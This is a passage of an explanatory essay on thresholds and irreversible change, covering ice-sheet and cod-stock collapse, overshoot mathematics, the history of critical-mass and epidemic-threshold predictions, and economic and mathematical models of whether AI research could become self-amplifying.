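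The loss of an ice sheet is close to irreversible. In *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements*, Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues (2026) give a best estimate of 1.5°C of warming for the thresholds of both Greenland and West Antarctica, with ranges of 0.8 to 3°C and 1 to 3°C. Greenland's ice would take about 10,000 years to disappear and West Antarctica's about 2,000, and together they would raise the sea by around 10 metres. Snow could in principle rebuild an ice sheet, and some simulations of Greenland show at least partial regrowth when warming reverses. In East Antarctica, however, the ice that rests on ground below sea level holds the equivalent of another 19 metres. Regrowing it after a retreat would take cooling far below pre-industrial temperatures and then thousands of years, so its loss would be irreversible in practice.

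Some losses are irreversible even when no single threshold is crossed. Permafrost, or permanently frozen ground, thaws a little more with each increment of warming. Some of it may freeze again if temperatures fall, but the carbon it released built up so slowly that most of the loss is likely to be permanent.

Extinction is irreversible. In the fishing model used for cod, every term contains the size of the stock, so a stock of zero stays at zero even when fishing stops. The great auk, a flightless seabird, once bred in large numbers on an island off Newfoundland. Hunters killed the last known pair in Iceland in 1844, and no later restriction on hunting could have brought the species back. The last survivors of a species are therefore far more valuable than their numbers suggest, because even a stock at 1% of its former size may recover if conditions improve.

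### Northern cod since 1992

Enough cod survived for the stock to recover, but recovery took more than thirty years. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) puts the spawning stock's lowest point in 1995. The stock grew mainly between 2010 and 2016, then levelled off until 2024.

Fishing mortality (F) has been below 0.05 since 2004, compared with about 0.45 in the late 1980s. But by the assessment's estimate, natural mortality, which scientists once assumed to be 0.2, peaked at 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. That rate kills more than 90% of the fish in a year. Natural mortality has averaged 0.47 since 1995. The closure eventually removed almost all the fishing, but if the old assumption was right for the 1980s, the share of fish dying each year fell only from about 48% to 39%.

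The slow return therefore isn't proof of hysteresis, which requires two stable states under the same conditions. Conditions for cod had changed because capelin, the small fish they mainly eat, collapsed in 1991 and have not returned to their earlier numbers. The assessment attributes most of the cod's natural mortality since 2010 to the supply of capelin. Cod may have had only one stable state throughout, which fell to a lower level because there was less food.

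The official measure of recovery also changed in 2023, when Fisheries and Oceans Canada approved a new assessment method. The department now sets the limit below which the stock is in the "critical zone" at 40% of the spawning stock that would give the largest sustainable catch. This revision moved the cod stock out of the critical zone while its estimated weight was flat. The commercial fishery reopened in 2024, with authorised removals of 21,317 tonnes from all sources. The department had not yet defined the lower boundary of the "healthy zone" when it published an earlier assessment.

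The 2026 assessment estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, with a 95% interval of 423,000 to 696,000. That is 2.3 times the limit, and the department gives a 70% chance that the stock is in the healthy zone. It also warns that with each assessment, the stock's status has tended to improve more than the weight of cod justifies. One reason is that changes in natural deaths, growth and other traits have lowered the estimated size of a productive stock, and the limit falls with it.

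The campaign group Oceana Canada goes further in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery*, attributing the better status largely to the new limits and an upward adjustment of the estimate. It sees no meaningful increase in the amount of cod, which seems too strong a claim for the last two years, because in the same model the stock grows from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026. That growth is uncertain, though, because the scientists left out data from tagged fish since 2020, which conflicted with other evidence, and the 2025 research survey was incomplete.

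In June 2026 the minister raised the northern cod quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026). Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) puts total removals above 65,000 tonnes once foreign fleets and recreational fishing are included. In the assessment's closest scenario, 64,301 tonnes a year, the stock has a 44% chance of being smaller in 2029 than it is now.

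### Passing a threshold briefly

A system doesn't tip as soon as it crosses a threshold, and may not tip at all if the control parameter returns in time. In the lake equation, x moves at a speed of only 0.1 when r has just passed the fold at 0.385 by 0.1. If r falls back below 0.385 soon enough, x is still on the safe side of the unstable state and returns to where it was.

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how long such an overshoot can last. Let h be the greatest distance past the threshold and t the time spent beyond it. If the control parameter changes slowly and follows a parabola near its peak, the system avoids tipping when

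c × h × t² ≤ 16

Here c is the square of the system's recovery rate, divided by its distance from the threshold, measured just before the fold. In the lake equation c is about 6.9, so h × t² has to stay below 2.3. An overshoot of 0.1 can then last about 4.8 time units, and one of 0.4 can last 2.4. An overshoot four times as high can last only half as long because the time is squared. An example in the 2026 review by Ritchie and colleagues squares the height instead of the time, so doubling a 0.1°C overshoot cuts the allowed time from 100 years to 25. The formula gives 71 years.

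Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, restate the condition for warming that peaks and then settles at a lower level:

(peak − threshold)/(threshold − final level) < 16 × (recovery time/time beyond the threshold)²

Suppose the threshold is 2°C, and warming peaks at 2.25°C before settling at 1.5°C. A system that takes 100 years to recover from a disturbance could withstand about 570 years above the threshold, while one that takes 10 years could withstand only about 57.

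The 2021 paper compares a slow ice cap with a low threshold to a fast-reacting Amazon forest with a higher one. In one scenario, warming peaks at 3.5°C and takes 350 years to settle at 1.5°C. The ice cap disappears, but the forest survives because warming never reaches its threshold. In the other, warming peaks at 5°C but settles at 1.5°C after 120 years. The ice cap survives, but the forest dies back. Fast systems therefore limit how high warming can safely peak, while slow ones limit the level at which it can safely settle.

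These models are very simple, the researchers chose the thresholds themselves, and they acknowledge that cooling from 5°C so quickly may be impossible with available technology. The rule also overestimates the safe time for large overshoots. Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations*, solved the case in which the parameter jumps past the threshold, stays there and jumps back. When the overshoot is five times the parameter's initial distance below the threshold, quadrupling it cuts the safe time by a factor of almost four, rather than the two the rule predicts. Keeping an overshoot short also doesn't prevent tipping caused by random fluctuations or by how fast the parameter changes.

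The time spent above a threshold matters. The 2026 review estimates that five parts of the climate system would be about as likely as not to tip if warming stabilised at 2°C, but only three would be if warming peaked at 2°C and returned to 1.5°C within 100 years. According to CICERO, a climate research centre in Oslo, the review's co-leader Norman Steinert considers shortening an overshoot arguably even more important than lowering its peak.

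### Trial and error when a crossing is permanent

People usually find limits by going slightly past them and stepping back. To see what changes when they can't step back, we can start with the reversible case. In the earlier example, a control parameter has safely reached 60 under a uniform prior, so the next step of 5 units has a 12.5% chance of crossing the threshold. Suppose a safe step brings a gain of 50, and a crossing causes a loss of 20 before someone reverses it. The average gain from the step is then about 41 (0.875 × 50 − 0.125 × 20), so it is worth taking. If it crosses the threshold, people also learn where the threshold is and can stay just below it from then on.

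If the crossing is permanent and loses 500, the same step is worth −19 on average, and staying put is better. A measurement that showed in advance whether the step would cross the threshold, as an inverse neutron count can, would then be worth about 44, because it would let people take safe steps they would otherwise have to give up. If the crossing is reversible, the measurement is worth 2.5, because it only avoids a 12.5% chance of losing 20.

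The ability to respond, by contrast, is more useful when a crossing is reversible. A good emergency plan might reduce the harm of a reversible crossing from 20 to 5. If the crossing is permanent, the plan can help only during an overshoot, while there is still time to bring the parameter back, and can do little once the system has tipped.

People can still learn from permanent losses if there are many similar systems. Deaths in criticality accidents were permanent, but accidents became rarer after other plants replaced their unsafe vessels. Managers of other lakes can likewise learn from a lake that stays murky for decades. People can't learn this way about the Greenland ice sheet, since there is only one, and they may not be able to learn this way about the release of a powerful AI system if nobody can recall the copies.

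In slow systems, a crossing may also go unnoticed. Their slowness makes a safe overshoot possible, but it also delays any visible sign that one has begun. The 2026 review reports that scientists have no empirical method for detecting that a climate system has passed its threshold before it starts to change state, and that present warming may already exceed the thresholds of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets.

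## Predicting a threshold from theory before any event

When crossing a threshold is permanent and nobody can detect it in time, people need to know beforehand where the threshold lies. Scientists have calculated thresholds from theory alone several times, and their calculations show which parts of such predictions are reliable.

### Szilard's chain reaction

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford gave a speech dismissing the idea of drawing power from atoms. Past experiments supported him, since physicists had to put far more energy into splitting nuclei than they got out. The speech annoyed the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who was then in London. Rincón Educativo's *Leó Szilárd conceives the idea of the nuclear chain reaction* dates his answer, the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, to 12 September, when he was waiting to cross a street.

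Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. Leo Szilard reasoned that if an element released two neutrons for every one it absorbed, the reaction could sustain itself. A small lump would lose too many neutrons to sustain the reaction. According to Leo Szilard Online's *Invention and Discovery*, the patent application he filed on 4 July 1934 already included the concept of a critical mass.

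Szilard had a control parameter, the size of the lump, and a reason to expect a threshold. But he didn't know of any element that behaved this way, so he couldn't calculate the critical size or be sure there was one. He tested some candidates without success. After the discovery of fission in uranium, he and Walter Zinn found in March 1939 that each fission released about two neutrons. They measured this in an amount of uranium that was nowhere near critical.

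### The critical mass of uranium-235

In 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Birmingham, published a formula for the critical size at which a lump of material can sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* explains that he put no numbers into the formula because physicists knew the quantities only roughly. A few months later his colleague Otto Frisch asked him what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235.

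Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, assumed that each fission releases 2.3 neutrons and that the metal has a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre. They also needed the fission cross-section, which is the target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron. They took it to be 10 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres) and ignored neutrons that bounce off nuclei without splitting them. At that density a cubic centimetre holds about 3.8 × 10²² nuclei, so a neutron travels on average

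1/(3.8 × 10²² × 10⁻²³) ≈ 2.6 cm

before it causes a fission. Their formula put the critical radius at 0.8 times this distance, or 2.1 cm, which makes a sphere of about 600 grams. The modern value is 46 kg, so the estimate was about 77 times too low.

The formula that Los Alamos used from 1943 shows how this happened:

critical radius = 1.81/(n√((ν − 1)σ_T σ_F)) × 1/(1 + 0.9(ν − 1)σ_F/σ_T)

Here n is the number of nuclei per unit volume, ν the number of neutrons per fission, σ_F the fission cross-section, and σ_T the transport cross-section, which also includes most of the collisions that only deflect a neutron. The table gives estimates that Mark Chadwick recalculated with this formula in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021).

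| Estimate | σ_F (barns) | ν | σ_T (barns) | Mass from the formula (kg) | Mass reported (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | 10 | 2.3 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.6 |
| British committee, 1941, most likely | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8.5 | 9 |
| British committee, 1941, pessimistic | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 44.5 | 43 |
| Robert Oppenheimer, 1943 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4 | 77 | 60 |
| Hans Bethe, 1943 | 1.6 | 2 | 5 | 85 | 83 |
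| Modern data | 1.24 | 2.57 | 5 | 55 | 46 |

Most of the error came from the fission cross-section. If we change only that number in the first row, from 10 barns to 1.24, the formula gives 68 kg instead of 0.44. The radius depends on the cross-sections and the mass depends on the cube of the radius, so an eightfold error in one input can become an error of more than a hundredfold in the mass. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) describes the 10 barns as about twenty times the value known in 1940 and notes that physicists also knew then that uranium scatters many neutrons.

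It is much easier to predict whether a critical mass exists than to predict its size. The formula gives a finite radius whenever ν is above one, and two independent experiments had already put ν near 2.3. Frisch and Peierls therefore had good reason to claim that a bomb was possible, even though they had no good basis for estimating its size. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) similarly judges their analysis fundamentally sound.

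Other physicists corrected the size before anyone had enough uranium-235 to test it. James Chadwick knew of an American experiment in which natural uranium showed a cross-section of 0.003 barns at an energy too low to split uranium-238. Only about one nucleus in 139 is uranium-235, so this implied about 0.4 barns for uranium-235. He suspected that was too low, because the nucleus has an area of about 1.7 barns, and started a programme of measurements in Liverpool. By the summer of 1941 the British estimate was 9 to 43 kg. Large spheres of enriched uranium didn't reach Los Alamos until April 1945.

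Some of the later accuracy was luck. Bethe's fission cross-section was too high and his neutron count too low, and these errors partly cancelled. Putting Oppenheimer's own inputs into the formula gives 77 kg, and Mark Chadwick suspects an arithmetic error.

In Germany, Werner Heisenberg mentioned critical masses from ten kilograms to several tons, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016). When he heard about Hiroshima, he doubted the news because he couldn't imagine that the Americans had obtained two tons of uranium-235. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025) concludes that he had apparently never done the calculation for a bomb before August 1945.

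### The epidemic threshold

Epidemics were common long before anyone had a theory of their threshold, but the records didn't explain why an outbreak stops. Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, asked whether it ends only when nobody is left to infect. In the simplest version of their model, S people are susceptible and I are infected:

dS/dt = −bSI

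dI/dt = (bS − g)I

Here b measures how easily the infection spreads and g is the rate at which infected people recover or die. The number of infected people grows only while S, the number of susceptible people, is above the threshold g/b. If the illness lasts ten days on average, g is 0.1 a day. If b is 0.0001 a day, the threshold is 1,000 people.

With 950 susceptible people, a few cases lead to a small cluster that fades, but with 1,100, the outbreak grows until the number still susceptible falls to the threshold of 1,000. Infections then decline, but people who are already ill keep infecting others. *The Threshold Theorem of epidemiology* shows that when a population starts just above the threshold, the total number of cases is about twice the initial excess. Here the excess is 100, so the rule predicts about 200 cases. The exact solution is 194, which leaves about 900 people who never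 catch the disease. The rule is less accurate further from the threshold. For 1,500 susceptible people, it predicts 1,000 cases, while the exact answer is 874.

Doctors can estimate the two constants in small outbreaks by observing how long people stay ill and how many others they infect. Kermack and McKendrick compared their curve with deaths from plague in Bombay in 1905 and 1906. The match was good but is weak evidence, because they chose the curve's constants to fit the deaths and the model leaves out the rats and fleas that carry plague. Animal experiments allow a better test because researchers can control the number of susceptible animals. In *Contributions to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, Kermack and McKendrick later applied the theory to epidemics of a viral disease in laboratory mice, and MacTutor's *Contributions to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* lists a further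 paper on mouse typhoid.

The model's main error is assuming that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Where contacts are as unequal as in the sexual networks that mpox entered in 2022, the model can predict that a population is below the threshold when it is above it, or the reverse.

### Stommel's two boxes

The idea that salt helps the Atlantic current sustain itself goes back to the American oceanographer Henry Stommel. In 1961 he modeled an ocean as two well-mixed boxes of water, one warm and salty and the other cold and fresher. Temperature and salt push the current between the boxes in opposite directions. At the time, nobody had seen such a current collapse or found the abrupt jumps in Greenland's ice cores.

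A common simplified version keeps the temperature difference fixed. Let x be the effect of salt on density as a fraction of the effect of temperature, so that the strength of the current is 1 − x. Let F be the supply of fresh water to the cold box, in suitable units. In a steady state, the current has to carry salt north as fast as fresh water dilutes it:

F = x(1 − x)

The right-hand side has a maximum of 0.25, at x = 0.5. As F rises from zero, the current weakens from 1 to 0.89 at F = 0.1, 0.72 at F = 0.2 and 0.5 at F = 0.25. Beyond that the strong current has no steady state, and the flow drops and reverses. In this version the flow stays reversed until F returns to zero.

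Stommel's model explained why a current could have a threshold, but he had no good value for the constant that sets how much current a given density difference drives. Laboratory measurements show accurately how heat and salt affect the density of seawater, but nobody had measured this constant in the Atlantic, where winds and tides also move and mix the water. In 2003 John Whitehead and colleagues produced two states of flow in a laboratory tank under the same conditions, which supports the mechanism. Their experiment can't show where the threshold lies in the Atlantic, or whether other processes remove it. Climate models still give different results on both questions, more than sixty years after Stommel's model.

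### Why the atmosphere did not catch fire

Theory can also rule a threshold out. During the Second World War, some physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and whether the heat would spread the reaction around the world. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument against this in August 1946, in report LA-602. The first test had taken place a year earlier, so the physicists had relied on earlier versions of the calculation.

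The control parameter is the temperature of the heated air. The reaction spreads only if fusion adds energy faster than radiation removes it. Nobody had measured how easily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the report made worst-case assumptions: that the nuclei fused whenever they touched, which gave a cross-section of about 2 barns, and that every fusion released the largest plausible energy. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, with the smallest margin, a factor of about 1.6, just above 100 billion degrees. For comparison, experiments that fired neutrons at nitrogen had found cross-sections of at most about an eighth of a barn.

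Heating enough air would also be very hard. The report considered a sphere of air with a radius of 57 metres. Heating it to 100 billion degrees would take the energy from the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of uranium. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains".

The report mentioned a distant chance that the air might burn in some less simple way, and recommended more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds the argument convincing but points out that it gives no basis for calculating a probability. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, nevertheless reportedly told an interviewer that he would have stopped if the chance of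 catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Bethe thought Compton had invented the figure and that it was far too large.

More than 2,000 nuclear tests have since left the atmosphere intact. The tests are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because nobody would have survived to record an ignition. A second calculation, by Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood in 1979, is more useful. They found that a reaction could spread through the oceans only if the water held twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

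### Castle Bravo

Eight years after LA-602, the same laboratory seriously underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. It tested the bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

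The fuel combined deuterium with lithium, 40% of it lithium-6 and the rest lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, which fuses with deuterium and releases more neutrons. The designers assumed that lithium-7 would do almost nothing, but a neutron above about 2.8 million electronvolts can also split it into tritium and helium, and fusion produces neutrons of 14 million electronvolts. The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon* calls the result a "tritium bonus". *The Black Hole Case* (2009) instead attributes the extra yield to a reaction in which lithium-7 gives off two neutrons and becomes lithium-6, which also happens but matters less. It adds that the same assumption caused a second bomb in the series, Castle Romeo, to yield 11 megatons, three times the prediction.

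Frisch and Peierls used the right reactions but a wrong constant, whereas the Bravo designers left out a reaction. The two Los Alamos calculations also had different aims. LA-602 exaggerated every danger to see whether a fire could spread even then, so a moderate mistake would not have changed the answer. The Bravo figure was a best guess, with no allowance for a missing reaction.

### How far to trust a threshold theory

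These mistakes support a serious objection to relying on theory, which is that theories nobody has checked against events are often wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put it in terms of probability. If X is a catastrophe and A means that the argument about it is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is about one in a million. "Probing the Improbable" treats a one in 1,000 chance of a flawed argument as optimistic, because research on retractions suggests that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received close scrutiny, and many errors never lead to a retraction. The paper distinguishes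 errors of theory, model and calculation. Leaving out lithium-7 was an error in the model, and Oppenheimer's 60 kg was probably an error of calculation.

Doubt of this kind also applies to theories that predict a danger. Anyone can imagine a threshold for anything, and if a clean record doesn't count against it, the idea may seem impossible to refute. The successful theories were easier to check than this suggests, because they met three conditions:

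1. They named a control parameter.
2. They gave an equation for its critical value.
3. The constants in that equation could be measured below the threshold.

The third condition lets people test a theory without crossing the threshold. If uranium had released fewer than one neutron per fission, measurements on a small sample would have shown it, and Frisch and Peierls would have had to give up the idea of a bomb. The theory also predicts what happens on the way to the threshold. Fermi's group confirmed this when neutron counts in their growing pile followed the expected curve.

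| Threshold | Control parameter | Critical value | What measurements below it could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 bomb | Mass of the metal | 46 kg for a bare sphere | Neutrons per fission and cross-sections, using small samples |
| Epidemic | Number of susceptible people | g/b | Length of illness and ease of spread, from small outbreaks |
| Burning atmosphere | Temperature of the air | None, since losses always exceed gains | Rate of energy loss, but not the fusion rate, so the report assumed the worst |
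| Atlantic current | Supply of fresh water | F = 0.25 in Stommel's units | Density of seawater, but not the current it drives |

The "strangelet" scenario meets none of the conditions. Before the RHIC particle collider opened in New York State, some people worried that it might create lumps of hypothetical "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of it. Kent lists five assumptions that would all have to be true for this to happen, starting with the existence of stable strange matter. Nobody had any strange matter to measure, so physicists turned to the record of natural collisions. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Depending on the assumptions, this put an upper limit on the chance of catastrophe over ten years of between 2 in 100 billion and 1 in 100,000. Kent objects that even a risk of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to an average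 of 60,000 deaths. The actual risk may well be zero, but an upper limit is the best that a record can provide when a theory has no measured constants.

Small-scale measurements also have to cover the right conditions. Lithium-7 reacts very little with slow neutrons, so slow-neutron tests would have supported the Castle Bravo designers' assumption that it was nearly inert. Exposing a small piece of lithium-7 to a beam of 14-million-electronvolt neutrons in a laboratory would have revealed the reaction they missed.

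## Whether AI research can become self-amplifying

The best-known prediction of a threshold in AI dates from 1965, long before there was any evidence for it. The British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that the explosion happens only if this step repeats, with each machine better than the last at building its successor.

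Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" for this process and compared it to a nuclear pile. In Grace's account, adding intelligence to a system may do little until it reaches a critical level, when a chain reaction of improvements begins and runs much faster than the people who assembled the system. The comparison is with a single pile reaching critical mass, not with the jump in explosive power that nuclear weapons brought, for which Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI. The comparison is therefore a reason to look for a threshold in AI research, but not to expect AI to advance as abruptly as weapons did.

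### One variable or two

The comparison has a weak point. A pile has two separate quantities, a control parameter and a state variable, so extra neutrons don't change k. In the simplest models of self-improving AI, one quantity does both jobs, because the intelligence that grows also produces the growth. Ord gives the usual equation as

dA/dt = c × A^r

Here A is capability, c is a constant, and r measures how strongly capability speeds up its own growth. When r is 1, A grows exponentially. When r is 0.8, A keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls to 63% of the starting value by the time A has risen tenfold. When r is 1.1, the percentage growth rate has risen by 26% at the same point, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

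Since r is fixed, this system cannot switch from one kind of growth to the other at any level of capability. A fire is a closer comparison than a pile, because a fire produces the heat it needs to keep burning. Several models from 2026 bring back the second quantity by treating capability as the state variable and the strength of the feedback as a control parameter, which changes as AI becomes more useful to researchers.

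AI also differs from uranium below the threshold. A chain of fissions dies out, while AI keeps improving because people and computers keep working on it. Capability therefore grows on both sides of the threshold, but the growth slows down below it and speeds up above it.

### When the feedback exceeds one

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states the condition for self-amplification in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The paper's central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model to the same ability takes half as much computing power.

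Better algorithms affect the search for further ones in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI systems more capable, which helps with the search. Acceleration sustains itself when

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

Suppose a 1% gain in algorithms speeds up discovery by 0.3% directly. It also raises capability by 0.5%, and each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 1%. The total speedup is 0.8%, less than the original 1% gain, so progress slows unless people add more researchers or computers. If AI becomes more useful in research, so that each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 1.6%, the total is 1.1% and progress accelerates with no extra inputs. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect of a 1% gain is well below 1%.

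More capable AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more computers and so adds further feedback loops. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that when several research sectors help each other, growth explodes if the technological and economic loops together overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The result depends on full automation of software research, which nobody has achieved.

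### A rough estimate of the present value

To put numbers into their condition, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three terms that has to exceed one:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of algorithmic progress

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency, staff numbers and computing power for experiments have all roughly tripled each year, so this term is set at 1. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts scores from many tests on one scale. The index rises by about 6.5 points when computing power for training grows by a factor of 2.7, and the calculation assumes that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The product therefore passes 1 when one extra point raises research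 productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The actual gain per point is the hardest number to find. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the three terms multiply to about 0.56.

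Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The table gives the threshold for each estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, assuming that research inputs triple every year.

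| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.10 | 7% |

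Anyone who accepts both the tenfold estimate and the fourfold productivity gain would conclude that AI research has already crossed the threshold. But faster growth in inputs would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total inputs were growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, the requirement in the middle row would be 32% per point.

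Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to make AI research self-amplifying, but that it seems to be strengthening. For example, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of them work at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, and they call the calibration "very loose" in a METR note. They also write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

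### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by asking what becomes of a single improvement. He defines

R_AI = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much an improvement could raise the productivity of later research. χ is the fraction of that potential that reaches the next system after testing, integration and training. σ is the rate at which progress gets harder. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, then R_AI is 0.75, and the effect of an improvement fades over successive generations of AI. If the laboratory gets better at turning ideas from AI into working systems and χ rises to 0.8, R_AI is 1.2 and the effect grows.

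The formula does not include AI's level of capability, so the threshold could come before or after AI matches human researchers. It also leaves out the number of researchers and the budget. In this model, a laboratory that doubles its research effort advances faster but gets no closer to the threshold, because the extra effort speeds up the feedback and the rise in difficulty equally. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence that AI research has become self-amplifying.

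A laboratory that has just crossed the threshold may notice nothing unusual. With R_AI at 1.2 and a development cycle of half a year, an extra improvement can multiply by at most 1.2 per cycle, or a factor of 1.44 a year. More research effort cannot raise that limit unless the cycle gets shorter. The change is even harder to see when research is slower. If rising difficulty alone would shrink the extra improvement at a rate of 0.2 a year, the same R_AI makes it grow by only about 3.6% a year, doubling in 19 years. A reactor with k at 1.002 looks almost steady for the same reason.

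Burtsev ran simulations with several values of *a*, in which χ rises with capability and research gets harder. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence at two points on an invented scale, and set the speed so that AGI would arrive in 24 years without feedback, roughly the time expert surveys suggest.

| Strength of feedback, a | Highest R_AI | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
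|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a at 3, R_AI starts at 0.75, peaks just above the threshold of one, and falls below it again well before AGI. The short period above the threshold leaves a lasting lead, but progress never looks like an explosion. Feedback that stays below the threshold still brings superintelligence forward by more than 20 years. Burtsev says that no direct measurements constrain a, the shape of χ or the rise in difficulty, so the dates illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

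The simulations also show the state variable changing the control parameter. Avalanches in a sandpile have a similar effect, but they return the pile to its critical point. In Burtsev's model, growing capability first raises R_AI, as AI takes over more of the work, and later lowers it, as improvements run out. A new scientific idea could raise R_AI again, so AI research might accelerate in several bursts.

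Laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none has crossed it alone. If two companies each have an R_AI of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs, their combined reproduction number is 1.1. Burtsev calculates the combined number from a matrix, as in the earlier example of children and adults who infect each other.

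### How long each round takes

Good's word "explosion" suggests growth without limit, and many economic models produce a singularity whenever the feedback is strong enough. Ord argues that this happens because the models assume continuous growth. In practice an AI system improves in steps, and each step takes time for design, training and testing, which he calls the generation time.

If every generation takes a year, capability stays finite at every date, however large each improvement is, because a singularity needs infinitely many generations in a finite time. Suppose instead that the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years, so the model has a singularity at year four. If the generations take one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total grows without limit and there is no singularity,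 even though the generation time still shrinks to zero. Ord proves that the generation time has to shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite. When the sum is finite, even a fixed gain per generation produces a singularity.

Real generation times probably have a minimum. Suppose the first generation takes 24 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, but never less than one month. If each generation improves capability by 20%, capability grows at about 10% a year at first. After five generations, which take just under four years, the growth rate levels off at nearly ninefold a year. Ord expects a pattern like this to be more realistic than a singularity: exponential growth at human speed, a period of acceleration, faster exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

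This makes the singularity in Davidson and colleagues' simulation less plausible as a forecast, but it is not very reassuring. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### Objections to self-amplification

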